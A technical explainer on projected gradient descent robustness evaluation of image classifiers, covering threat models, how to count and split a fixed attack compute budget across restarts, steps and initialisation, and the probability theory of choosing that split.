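# Splitting a fixed attack budget between random restarts, iterations and starting-point search in PGD robustness evaluation

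## How a PGD robustness test works and where its compute goes

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, tests how easily small changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer. Most of this testing is done on image classifiers. A network can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixel values have been shifted by amounts a person would barely notice. Researchers call such a shift an adversarial perturbation. PGD searches for one by following the network's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel affects the output.

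Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using PGD to measure robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD is a heuristic search, and the evaluator can use the available compute to run longer searches, run more of them, or choose better starting points. This choice affects the measured robustness.

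### What the attack may change

Before attacking, the evaluator has to specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the tests covered here, the attacker's goal is to make the network output any wrong label. The attacker has "white-box" knowledge, meaning full access to the network and its weights, and so can compute gradients.

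The capability is a limit on the size of the change. Write the image x as a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The attack may use any image in the set

$$\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x) = \{\,x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

The allowed inputs form the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") ball of radius ε around x, cut off where pixel values would leave the valid range. Each value may change by up to ε, and all of them may change by that much at once. Despite its name, the ball is a box centred on x. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is often 0.3.

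Real attackers need not stay within such a box, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A PGD robustness test aims to measure robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, defines this as the fraction of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, so an image doesn't count if even one allowed perturbation causes it to be misclassified.

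Many of the models that evaluators attack have gone through adversarial training, which builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed image with the highest loss L. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack found. The CIFAR-10 training used only seven PGD steps per image. Restarting the attack within a training batch showed no benefit, because each image returns later in training with a new random start. A robustness test has no later passes that could find what the attack missed on an image.

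### One attack step

PGD moves from one perturbed image to the next by the rule

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_x \hat{L}(f(x^{(k)}), y) \big) \Big)$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the perturbed image after k steps and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the network's output, a list of scores called logits, one per class. L̂ is a loss that grows as the network does worse on the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL̂ gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise that loss. The sign function throws away the sizes and keeps only the directions, so that every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same amount α, the step size. Finally Π, the projection, returns the result to the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ ball this is mere clipping: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, goes back to the nearest permitted value. (The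 attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the right word, but the name has stuck.)

The number of steps limits how far an attack can move. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts at one edge of its allowed range needs eight steps in the same direction to reach the other edge, so a shorter run cannot cross the range, whatever the gradients are. The older Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step of size ε from the original image, and Carlini and colleagues warn evaluators never to use it as their only attack.

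Textbook PGD uses the sign rule with a fixed step size. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that these settings were sub-optimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the previous year. They usually start with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its updates to past gradients, and shrink the step size during the run.

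The hat on L̂ marks it as a surrogate. What the evaluator cares about is whether the label is wrong, a yes-or-no matter with no slope to follow, so the attack climbs a smoother function instead. Gowal and colleagues list the two most common choices, written here in terms of the logits z:

$$\text{cross-entropy:}\quad \hat{L}(z,y) = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

$$\text{margin:}\quad \hat{L}(z,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

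The margin loss is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right one, so it is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, depends on the scores of all classes and has no single value that marks a mistake. Gowal and colleagues found little difference between the two losses on most models.

Using cross-entropy as the loss can make PGD fail. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the true class approaches one, until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. In their 100-step attack on a CIFAR-10 model, this happened for almost every pixel, and PGD had almost no effect. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which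 changes none of the model's decisions, the measured robustness fell sharply.

### The whole loop

A single sequence of steps from one starting point is a run. A full test of one image strings several runs together, as in this sketch, which follows the general algorithm of Gowal and colleagues with a slot added for work on the starting point:

```
repeat R times:
    choose a random starting image inside the ε-ball around x
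    optionally, take S steps to find a better starting image
    repeat K times:
        take one attack step on the surrogate loss
        if the network now gives a wrong label:
            report "broken" and stop
report "not broken"
```

R is the number of runs, counting the first, so that one run without any repetition is R = 1. K is the number of attack steps in each run. S is the number of initialisation steps, which is zero in plain PGD. One method that uses them, output diversified initialisation, pushes the network's outputs in a random direction for a few steps before the attack on the loss begins. If every step costs one gradient evaluation, meaning one forward and one backward pass through the network, the budget for an image is

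$$B = R \times (S + K)$$

B is the most compute the attack can use on one image. The loop stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy images use little of B, while images on which every attempt fails use all of it.

An image counts as broken if any of the R runs breaks it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, tested small clothing-image classifiers with three runs of 20 steps and kept the worst result for each image, using at most 60 attack steps per image. Averaging over runs instead measures how often a typical run succeeds. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports such averages as its main results. Attacking the same models again from three random starts per input raised the success rate on all four datasets.

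### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, because anyone can feed the altered image to the network and check the label. A failed attack shows only that R of the enormous number of possible paths through the box led to no mistake, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing the true value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so evaluators usually report the upper bound for models of realistic size.

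Exact answers exist for some small networks, and they show how far PGD can underestimate the error rate. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) turned the question of whether the box contains a misclassified image into an optimisation problem that a solver can settle completely. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of the test images, but the true figure was 48.98%. Relying on PGD would therefore have given a robust accuracy of about 61% instead of 51%. On a network of the same design with ε = 0.1, PGD's error rate was only about a quarter of a percentage point too low.

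According to Tjeng and colleagues, a run succeeds if and only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, the region from which the steps lead to that example. PGD failed most often on images whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away, close to the surface of the box, where the basins are probably small.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one such failure. Ten PGD runs of 200 steps could not change the label of a handwritten "eight", but an exact solver found an allowed perturbation that changed it to "two". That perturbation was in a corner of the box, and PGD bounces between the edges without reaching such a corner unless the step size shrinks far enough. Over a large part of the box, the gradients also pointed somewhere else. Better-controlled steps might stop the bouncing, while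 the misleading gradients seem more like a reason to try other starting points. Both remedies draw on the same fixed budget, so compute used for one is unavailable for the other.

Mądry and colleagues had reasons for more confidence. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, while granting that isolated higher peaks might exist. But similar losses need not mean the same label. On an image where the network is barely right, a small gain in loss is enough to break it. Their own results for one adversarially trained MNIST model, with ε = 0.3, move with the settings:

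| Runs (R) | Steps per run (K) | Most gradient evaluations per image | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The model is the same in every row, but its measured robustness is almost four points higher in the first row than in the last. Gowal and colleagues later lowered the figure to 88.21% with carefully tuned PGD. Each row uses a different budget, so the table doesn't show how to divide a fixed one. It does show that splitting the budget badly can only make a model look more robust than it is. The test's output doesn't reveal this mistake.

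Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial perturbations still exist. The vanishing cross-entropy gradient above is a mild case. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking, through operations with no usable derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. They designed attacks for these defences that broke six completely and one partially. Extra steps or restarts help little against masking because they use the same bad gradients. The usual check is to run a gradient-free attack, which should do worse than a gradient-based one if the gradients are useful. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports this expected pattern for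 a new CIFAR-10 defence, with accuracy of 81.81% under the gradient-free Square Attack and 76.63% under AutoAttack, a standard suite built around PGD. No single test covers every kind of model, and the literature synthesis *Auto-ART* (2026) still lists masking as an unsolved problem.

### The question of the split

Suppose the gradients are sound and the evaluator can afford 1,000 gradient evaluations per image. Over a test set of 10,000 images that already comes to as many as ten million. The same 1,000 will buy

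- 10 runs of 100 attack steps each,
- 50 runs of 20 attack steps each, or
- 50 runs with 2 initialisation steps and 18 attack steps each.

Long runs have more steps in which to increase the loss, and some variants of PGD can take advantage of them. APGD, for example, sets its step sizes according to the number of steps it has. Short runs try five times as many starting points. The last option gives up a tenth of the attack steps to search for better starting points.

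General advice does not settle how to split a fixed budget between restarts and steps. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have proved effective, and they also tell evaluators to check that doubling the number of steps does not break more images. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they expect white-box attacks to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Ten starts of 1,000 steps would use ten times the budget in the example, so staying within it would require fewer starts or fewer steps. Gowal and colleagues recommend more of both when compute is plentiful, but call the relationship between restarts and steps "unclear" when it is limited.

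## Counting the budget so that attacks are compared fairly

A comparison of two splits is fair only if both use the same amount of compute. Papers on attacks count compute in different ways, and some leave part of it out. An attack with uncounted steps can succeed on more images than another attack simply because it ran for longer.

### What each part of the formula costs

Gradient evaluations account for almost all of the compute in B = R × (S + K). Drawing a random starting image takes very little, so nearly all of a restart's compute goes to the S + K steps that follow. An initialisation step has a different aim from an attack step, but it also uses one gradient evaluation. Leaving S out of the count therefore gives any method that uses initialisation steps extra compute that isn't counted in its budget.

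Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, appear to have left initialisation steps out of the budget. In one experiment they allocated 500 iterations to each image, as five runs of 100 attack steps, and gave some of the attacks 10 extra initialisation steps per run. Plain PGD then uses 5 × 100 = 500 gradient evaluations, and a version with initialisation uses 5 × (10 + 100) = 550. Ten percent more compute can hardly explain the largest gap they found between attacks with and without initialisation, almost 17 points of robust accuracy on one model, but it might explain the smallest, 0.09 points. The error grows as runs get shorter, so ten uncounted steps before a 20-step run would increase its compute by half. A fair design takes the initialisation steps out of the attack's allowance, so that k plain attack steps are compared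 with two initialisation steps and k − 2 attack steps.

### Several target classes and randomised models

Some attacks aim at particular wrong classes in turn. With T target classes and r runs per class, the total is R = T × r runs. One run of 100 steps for each of nine classes therefore uses 900 attack steps.

Randomised models add another factor. Some defences alter the input at random before classifying it, for example by dropping pixels, so the gradient differs each time the attack computes it, even at the same image. Athalye and colleagues attack the average behaviour of such a model. If t is a random transformation of the input, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, which the attack can estimate from M samples:

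$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t \, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_x f(t_m(x))$$

This technique is known as expectation over transformation, or EOT. If every step averages M gradients, the full count becomes

$$B = T \times r \times (S + K) \times M$$

Croce and Hein set M to 20 in the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. At that setting, 1,000 gradient evaluations are enough for only 50 steps in total.

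Setting M too low can waste the rest of the budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a defence that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image. The defence's own evaluation had used many random restarts, which typically don't help enough if the gradient at each step ignores the randomness. The new attack averaged the gradient over 40 random masks. At 200 steps, the length of the original attack, one such run uses 8,000 gradient evaluations.

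In tests of another randomised defence, *DRIFT* (2025) reports that going from 5 to 20 samples per step lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at ε between 4/255 and 8/255. The 20-sample attacks used four times the compute, so the result doesn't show whether extra restarts or steps would have lowered accuracy as much with the same compute.

### A cap on passes

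Counting passes by hand works only if the evaluator knows what an attack's code does. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) automates the count by wrapping the network in code that records every forward and backward pass. It allows 2,000 passes in total per image, or 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one of each per step. Once an image reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation found so far, because some attacks return only their last one.

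AttackBench scores attacks by how small a perturbation they need. PGD works at a fixed ε, so it must be run at several values to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds. The search tries ten values, first by doubling or halving ε and then by binary search, and all ten attempts share a single budget of 2,000 passes. The recorded counts for PGD, 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, are consistent with ten attempts of 99 steps, each with one extra forward pass to check the final image.

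A default setting can greatly weaken an attack under such a cap. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations on a scale where 100% means matching the best result of all attacks combined. Under a threat model that limits the total change across all pixel values, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. They traced the drop to the number of random starts, one in the original and five in ART. The extra runs used up the passes before the search reached small values of ε. This is more a warning about unnoticed defaults than evidence against restarts, because a test at one fixed ε has no such search to cut short.

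### Operations, seconds and parallel runs

AttackBench's cap counts forward and backward passes equally. Floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, are a finer unit. An attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the network's weights, and in most layers computing the pixel gradients takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) count this way in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimating that 20 to 100 PGD steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once.

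Measured times roughly support weighting forward and backward passes equally. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) timed each stage of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Dividing its times by its pass counts suggests that a backward pass took about 1.2 times as long as a forward pass on two large networks and 1.6 times as long on a small one. The choice of network affects running time far more. About 5,800 passes per image took 548 seconds on the small network, a PreActResNet-18, and 6,046 seconds on a vision transformer. This difference shows up in operation counts but not in pass counts.

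Runtime also depends on the software. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 tests, a PGD-like attack from the FoolBox library took 692 seconds and PGD from the AdvLib library took 282, although they used almost the same number of passes. When Cinà and colleagues attacked images one at a time, the two attacks took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The gap therefore probably came from how the libraries handle batches of images, since only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε.

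Restarts can run in parallel, but the steps within a run cannot, because each step begins from the image that the previous one produced. With enough spare hardware, fifty runs of 20 steps could therefore finish in a fifth of the time that ten runs of 100 steps take, for the same budget B. This advantage mostly disappears in a test with thousands of images, which are enough to fill the processor without parallel restarts. Parallel runs also waste compute on easy images, since all of them have started by the time one succeeds.

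The gradients that EOT averages can also be computed in parallel, as long as they fit in memory. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which studies attacks that transfer between models, reports that going from 5 to 10 samples gained little but greatly increased the running time, because the extra evaluations did not all fit in memory at once.

Gradient evaluations are the most useful unit for choosing a split because they don't depend on the hardware or the library. They give a fair comparison only if every attack does the same work per iteration.

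### Equal iterations at unequal cost

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, does more work per iteration than PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each iteration uses a forward and a backward pass to approximate the nearby decision boundary by a flat surface, and moves the image towards it. A second forward pass checks the new label. If the label is wrong, the attack moves part of the way back towards the original image and tries to find a closer mistake. Each run ends with a short search that takes three more forward passes. For N runs of K iterations the cost is

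$$N \times \big[\, K \times (2 \text{ forward} + 1 \text{ backward}) + 3 \text{ forward} \,\big]$$

One run of 100 iterations costs 303 passes, against 200 for 100 steps of PGD.

Even this formula can undercount the passes. The untargeted version of FAB looks for the nearest boundary with any wrong class, so it needs a gradient for each of them. AttackBench recorded 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes for one implementation on CIFAR-10. Those numbers fit 180 iterations with two forward and nine backward passes each, one backward pass for every wrong class. An iteration then takes eleven passes instead of three. The targeted version targets one wrong class at a time, so the number of passes per iteration doesn't grow with the number of classes.

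### What AutoAttack costs

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. It starts with one run of APGD on the cross-entropy loss. Targeted versions of APGD and FAB follow, each aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Each gradient-based run has 100 iterations. The table compares the number of passes for an image that no attack breaks with the average per image that Melis and colleagues measured on an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10.

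| Stage | Iterations | Forward passes, unbroken image | Backward passes, unbroken image | Total passes measured, average image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 | 100 | 100 | 196 |
| APGD, targeted | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 | 1,244 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 | 1,800 | 900 | 1,850 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 3,393 |
| Whole suite | | 7,800 | 1,900 | 6,683 |

The totals for an unbroken image leave out the 27 forward passes of FAB's final searches, but the measurements are precise enough to detect them. With those passes included, FAB uses 2,727 passes per surviving image. Since 67.8% of the images survived to that stage, the average over all images is 1,849, close to the 1,850 that Melis and colleagues measured.

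The count also holds up on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a bigger network, a WideResNet-70-16, and 65.88% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survived. The expected cost of those 6,588 images is

- 6,588 × 7,800 ≈ 51.4 million forward passes
- 6,588 × 1,900 ≈ 12.5 million backward passes

Liu and colleagues recorded 51.2 million forward passes and 12.9 million backward passes. Both figures should be slightly higher than the estimate, which ignores the images that AutoAttack broke. The forward count is instead slightly lower, so it probably leaves out some small item.

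Square Attack makes almost two-thirds of the forward passes. On the three networks without gradient masking, Melis and colleagues found that FAB and Square Attack together raised the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, although they made more than three-quarters of all passes. On a fourth network, which relied on masking, Square Attack alone raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Square Attack is therefore useful when gradients may be misleading, but an evaluator who has already ruled that out could use its passes elsewhere.

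For randomised models, Croce and Hein drop FAB, run APGD once on each of two untargeted losses, and average 20 gradients per step. They run Square Attack for only 1,000 iterations, with 20 forward passes each. An unbroken image therefore takes 24,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes, nearly three times the total of the standard version, even though the attacks run for far fewer iterations.

Counting passes can also show that a test did not do what its label suggests. Melis and colleagues switched EOT on and off in AutoAttack and saw little difference in its success. But the count for the two APGD stages rose only from 1,440 to 1,447 passes, whereas averaging even two gradients per step would have roughly doubled it. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the value of averaging.

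### The budget on paper and the budget spent

B is only a nominal budget, since an attack that succeeds early spends less. If a share a of the images survives and the broken ones cost b on average, the mean cost per image is

$$a \times B + (1 - a) \times b$$

This average depends on both the model and the attack. AutoAttack used 6,683 passes per image on the WideResNet-28-10 but only 1,818 on the masked network, where few images survived to the end. Under a different threat model, which limits the straight-line distance from the original image to 0.5, the attack succeeded on fewer images on the same WideResNet, and the average rose to 8,112. A low average can come from an efficient attack or a weak model, so attacks should be compared on the same models.

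When an attack stops also affects how much of its budget it uses. The first APGD run used 196 of its roughly 200 passes on average, even though it succeeded on 28.6% of the images. Early success saved almost no passes within that run, and the savings came from skipping later runs. If an attack drops broken images only between runs, dividing the same nominal budget into shorter runs saves more passes.

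An attack's measured speed-up can depend on whether forward or backward passes are counted. On the WideResNet-70-16, Liu and colleagues' A³ attack needed 4.49 million forward and 2.20 million backward passes, and left slightly fewer images unbroken than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack needed 11.4 times as many forward passes, 5.9 times as many backward passes and 9.6 times as many passes in total. The forward-pass ratio overstates A³'s advantage because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a gradient-free stage that uses only forward passes, and A³ has no equivalent.

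A larger nominal budget doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. One defence's original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient evaluations for each image it failed to break. Croce and Hein came within 0.03 percentage points of that result with AutoAttack, which used 1,900 backward passes and 7,800 forward passes.

### Costs outside the attack loop

Evaluators rarely count the compute they spend on tuning. If they try six step sizes on the whole test set and report the one that gives the lowest robust accuracy, they have used six times the stated budget. If an image counts as broken when any of the six breaks it, the trials are six restarts and should be counted in R. Choosing among the six step sizes on 100 separate images takes about 6% of the compute of one attack on 10,000 images.

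Croce and Hein avoided giving their own method this advantage when they compared APGD with ordinary PGD. They ran PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and took the best of the six versions for each model. PGD thus had six times the compute, and its version was chosen after the results were known. A single version of APGD still did better on 32 of 43 models with the cross-entropy loss.

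Some attacks train helper models first. LAFEAT, for example, trains new modules on the internal features of each network it attacks. Liu and colleagues consider the added computation unacceptable, and point out that the evaluator often has no access to the training data. The training adds more computation per test image when the test is smaller. Ten passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 500,000 gradient evaluations, which is 50 per image in a test on 10,000 images and 500 per image in a test on 1,000.

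Information from other images is harder to count in the budget. A³ uses random starting directions in its first run, records which of them led to success anywhere in the test set, and favours similar directions later. It also ranks the images by loss and stops attacking those that look hardest. None of this takes extra gradient evaluations, but it makes the result for one image depend on which other images are in the test set. A comparison with an attack that treats every image separately should mention this.

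Tuning and training that every new model requires count towards the budget, but the research that led to an attack does not. For example, Liu and colleagues first ran 50 restarts, each with 7 initialisation steps and 30 attack steps, on 11 models to find out which starting directions work. This took up to 1,850 gradient evaluations per image, but later users need not repeat it.

### When a step has no fixed cost

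All these counts assume that a step runs the whole network. Hou and colleagues drop that assumption. They noticed that the values inside a network change less and less from one PGD step to the next, especially in adversarially trained models, so recomputing every layer each time is partly wasted work. Write δ = 1 if the attack recomputes layer l at step t and δ = 0 if it reuses the stored output, and let C be the cost of the layer. The budget becomes

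$$\sum_{t} \sum_{l} C_{t,l} \, \delta_{t,l} \le C_{\text{total}}$$

A schedule sets which layers the attack computes at each step. Running fewer full steps is the special case that computes every layer up to some step and nothing after it, so the best schedule is at least as good as the best choice of step count. There are far too many schedules to search, so Spiking-PGD instead recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a set fraction since the previous step. The guarantee doesn't extend to this rule. Reusing an output would normally make the gradient through that layer zero, so the attack substitutes an approximate gradient based on the stored output.

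Hou and colleagues tested Spiking-PGD on three image datasets with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. They measured compute as the share of full computations relative to 20 steps of PGD. At equal compute, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than ordinary attacks, and its advantage was largest at small budgets. The results have two limitations for robustness testing. The largest budget was only 20 full steps, and the approximate gradient still requires backward work in the reused layers, so halving the forward computations would not halve the time.

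If the savings do carry over to larger budgets, later steps in a run would take less computation than early ones, and every restart would repeat the slower early steps. Longer runs would then be a better use of the same budget than B = R × (S + K) implies.

### What a paper should report

Readers can check whether a comparison was fair, and repeat it at another budget, if the paper gives:

- R, S and K for every attack, and whether the stated number of iterations includes S
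- the number of target classes, the runs per class and the number of gradients averaged at each step
- forward and backward passes for an unbroken image, as separate figures
- the average passes actually spent, the share of images that survived, and whether the attack stops within a run or only between runs
- running time, with the hardware, library and batch size
- how many settings the evaluator tried, on how many images, and whether the final test reused those images
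- any training for the particular model, and any information that the attack carries from one image to another
- operation counts that include the backward pass, if the attack skips parts of the network
- robust accuracy at several budgets, so that a reader can compare attacks at equal cost even if their full versions differ in length

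## What probability theory says about the best split

When two splits use the same amount of compute, the better one is the one more likely to break the image. That likelihood depends on the per-run success probability p(K), the chance that one run of K steps from a random start breaks a given image. In ordinary PGD, only the starting point is random, so Tjeng and colleagues equate the success rate of a single random start with the share of the ε-ball that lies in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example. With only K steps, a run must also start close enough to reach the adversarial example before it ends.

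Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input value, three classes and a linear classifier. Each run climbs to one end of the allowed interval, depending on which half it starts in, and the label is wrong at only one of the ends. Here p = 0.5, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Once a run reaches its end of the interval, more steps don't change the result, and only another start can help.

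### The success formula

If the runs are independent, all R of them fail with probability (1 − p(K))ᴿ, so the test breaks the image with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - p(K))^R$$

A budget of B pays for R = B / (S + K) runs. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln(1 - P) = -B \times \frac{-\ln(1 - p(K))}{S + K}$$

Because the budget only multiplies the fraction, the best K for a single image is the one that maximises the fraction, and it is the same for every budget, apart from rounding. When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the fraction is approximately the success probability per gradient evaluation. A run that uses twice as many gradient evaluations then has to be about twice as likely to succeed to match the shorter run on the same budget.

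For larger p the approximation undervalues long runs. At p = 0.5, for instance, −ln(1 − p) is 0.69.

If the run length K doesn't divide the budget evenly, the leftover steps can go to one shorter run. Lorenz (2016), in *Completion Probabilities and Parallel Restart Strategies under an Imposed Deadline*, includes this run as an extra factor. With q full runs, r leftover steps and no initialisation, the success probability is 1 − (1 − p(K))^q × (1 − p(r)).

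The fraction is also approximately the average hazard per gradient evaluation, where the hazard of step u is the chance that the attack succeeds at that step, given that it has not succeeded earlier in the run. This is because small hazards over a run add up to approximately −ln(1 − p(K)). Initialisation steps count as steps with zero hazard. Lengthening the runs helps as long as the added steps have a higher hazard than the average so far. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, use hazard to study when an AI agent should abandon a programming task and start again.

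Attacks on language models involve a similar trade-off. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide compute between optimising a prompt and sampling more responses.

### Two images with different best splits

Suppose the budget is 1,000 gradient evaluations per image. Image A sometimes breaks in short runs, and longer runs help only a little. Image B never breaks in fewer than 100 steps, but half of all 100-step runs break it. The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

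| Split | p for image A | Success on A | Success on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of 10 steps | 0.02 | 86.7% | 0% | 43.4% |
| 50 runs of 20 steps | 0.05 | 92.3% | 0% | 46.2% |
| 20 runs of 50 steps | 0.09 | 84.8% | 0% | 42.4% |
| 10 runs of 100 steps | 0.10 | 65.1% | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| 50 runs of 2 initialisation and 18 attack steps | 0.08 | 98.5% | 0% | 49.2% |

Although a 100-step run is twice as likely to succeed as a 20-step run, 20-step runs are the best plain split for image A because the hazard falls after step 20. It averages about 0.002 per step over the first ten steps and 0.003 over the next ten, then falls to 0.0014 between steps 20 and 50 and to 0.0002 after that. If a run has not succeeded by step 50, its remaining steps would be better used on a new run.

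Image B shows that the hazard rule can mislead when it is applied only to short runs. Its hazard is zero for the first 99 steps, so an evaluator who tried only runs of up to 50 steps would see no reason to try longer ones. Averaged over both images, long runs do much better, because short runs never succeed on image B.

### When initialisation steps pay

Initialisation steps use up budget without attacking the loss. In a run of fixed length K, spending the first S steps on initialisation helps if the K − S attack steps that follow are more likely to succeed than K plain steps. In the example, 2 initialisation steps followed by 18 attack steps succeed with probability 0.08, compared with 0.05 for 20 plain steps. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), which introduced output diversified initialisation, also keeps the total run length equal in its comparison.

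If the evaluator instead adds the S initialisation steps to a run and keeps all K attack steps, each run takes (S + K)/K times as much compute. For small p, the success probability per run must rise by about the same factor to make up for the fewer restarts. With two initialisation steps, that factor is 1.2 for a 10-step attack and 1.02 for a 100-step attack.

However, initialisation has to beat the best plain split, not just plain runs with the same number of attack steps. For image A, runs with two initialisation steps and ten attack steps would each have to succeed with probability above 0.030 to beat the 50 plain runs of 20 steps. Plain 10-step runs succeed with probability 0.02, so initialisation would have to raise that by half. For image B, the table assumes that short runs still have no chance of success after initialisation. Better starting points could change this, but only if the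 nearest mistake was within 18 steps of them.

### From one image to a test set

A test set contains images with many different success probabilities. If image i breaks in a single run with probability pᵢ, the expected robust accuracy after R runs per image is

$$\text{expected robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)^R$$

Images that the network gets wrong without any attack count as pᵢ = 1. After R runs, one more run lowers the expected accuracy by the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴿ, which can only shrink as R grows. The curve flattens because the easy images break early and the hard ones remain. The images most likely to break for the first time on the next run are those with pᵢ near 1/(R + 1), which is about 2% after 50 runs. Images with pᵢ = 0 never break, so the curve levels off at their share of the test set.

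The success rate of a single run doesn't determine how much restarts help. Suppose one run breaks 30% of the images. If every image has a 30% chance of being broken on each run, ten runs leave only 2.8% unbroken. If 30% of the images break on every run and the rest never break, ten runs leave 70% unbroken, the same as one run.

Between these extremes, the shape of the curve depends on how many images have a small but non-zero p. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected accuracy is 1/(R + 1). Nine runs then leave 10% of the images and 99 runs leave 1%, so each further tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times the compute. This is a power law, even though each image's chance of survival falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in language models that attempt mathematics problems repeatedly. Failure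 fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem but as a power law on average, because many problems had very low success rates. Repeated attempts to get harmful answers from models showed a similar pattern, except on one model that lacked this tail of very low rates.

Among breakable images, p tends to be low when the nearest adversarial example is almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues point out that training which pushed adversarial examples out to just inside the limit could therefore make a network look robust under PGD while leaving it breakable. More restarts would expose some of these images, but the smallest basins could require impractically many.

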